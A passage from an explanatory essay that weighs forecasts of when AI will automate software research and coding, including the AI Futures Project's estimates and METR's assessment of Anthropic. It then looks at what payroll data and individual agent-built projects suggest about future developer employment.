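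All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had guessed the key numbers for each method himself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought his version of the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

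### The November forecast and its weak points

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%.

Their new forecast focuses mainly on a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A lab whose AI can replace its researchers would presumably have little need for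 human coders either, so the forecast implies an Automated Coder by about the same time.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July to September 2027, extending the automation levels Anthropic reports for its own work gives late 2027, and self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the factor of 1.7, has a median of February 2027, or later if they also assume the factor was only 1.2 in May. Some of these methods don't account for AI speeding up its own development, so their dates may be too late.

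Kwa's evidence is different but gives the forecast some support. Kwa takes from Greenblatt a rule of thumb that the speed of AI progress depends on researchers' work to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the estimate of 1.7.

The most serious objection is that so much depends on one assessment of one company, and most of the key evidence is secret. If the total acceleration were 1.4, the lower estimate, instead of 2, AI's own contribution would also be smaller and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Several of the methods also use the same assessment or reports from the same staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

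Another objection is that the evidence comes largely from well-defined tasks. In Epoch AI's trial, models preferred their own work to better human work, which suggests that judgement may improve more slowly than coding. Halstead similarly worried in August that uplift could slow down once it is limited by how well agents reason about evidence and how reliably they follow intentions. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further over the next year.

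Even if the forecast is correct, we can conclude little from it about most software companies, because an AI lab can spend enormous sums on agents and score many of its results automatically. A company that sells invoicing software has a small budget and still has to wait for its customers and the tax authority.

### Fewer developers or none

The number of developers with jobs is

number of projects × developers per project

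If agents let two people do the work of ten, employment stays the same as long as companies start five times as many projects. Earlier programming tools had roughly this effect. But if projects need no developers at all, the jobs disappear however many projects companies start.

So far the data show no collapse or boom in employment that can be attributed to AI. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment at these firms. For engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a moderate loss of engineering jobs is still possible. Their data also end before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

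Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. AI is a plausible cause, since beginners do more of the well-defined tasks that agents do best. But interest rates rose over the same period, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected in 2025 that employment of developers and testers would grow 15% by 2034, but it made that forecast before agents could reliably do a day's work.

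These figures can't show how many developers a project needs, because official statistics count people by occupation, not by project. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, but names no such company. Individual projects give a better idea. Sumner, Faulkner and Carlini each directed agents through work that would normally take a team months or longer. All three were experts who stepped in when the agents went wrong. Their projects are strong evidence that one person can build a program with agents, but not that agents can build one alone. Bun also still had a whole team preparing its release.

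A company also gains much less from cutting its last developer than from cutting the others. If the invoicing company goes from ten developers to one, it saves 90% of their salaries. Cutting the last one saves only the remaining 10%, and leaves nobody who would recognise that the agents have misunderstood part payments. In the O-ring model, that developer's judgement is worth most when agents do everything else well. So companies may keep one or two developers on important products for some time after agents could manage most of the work alone.

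Projects with no developer will probably spread first among people who could never afford to hire one. The owner of a small shop can have an agent build a program that tracks her stock, and can tolerate its faults or have the agent rebuild it. This creates more software without taking anyone's job, but the program has to stay small enough for her to check whether it works.
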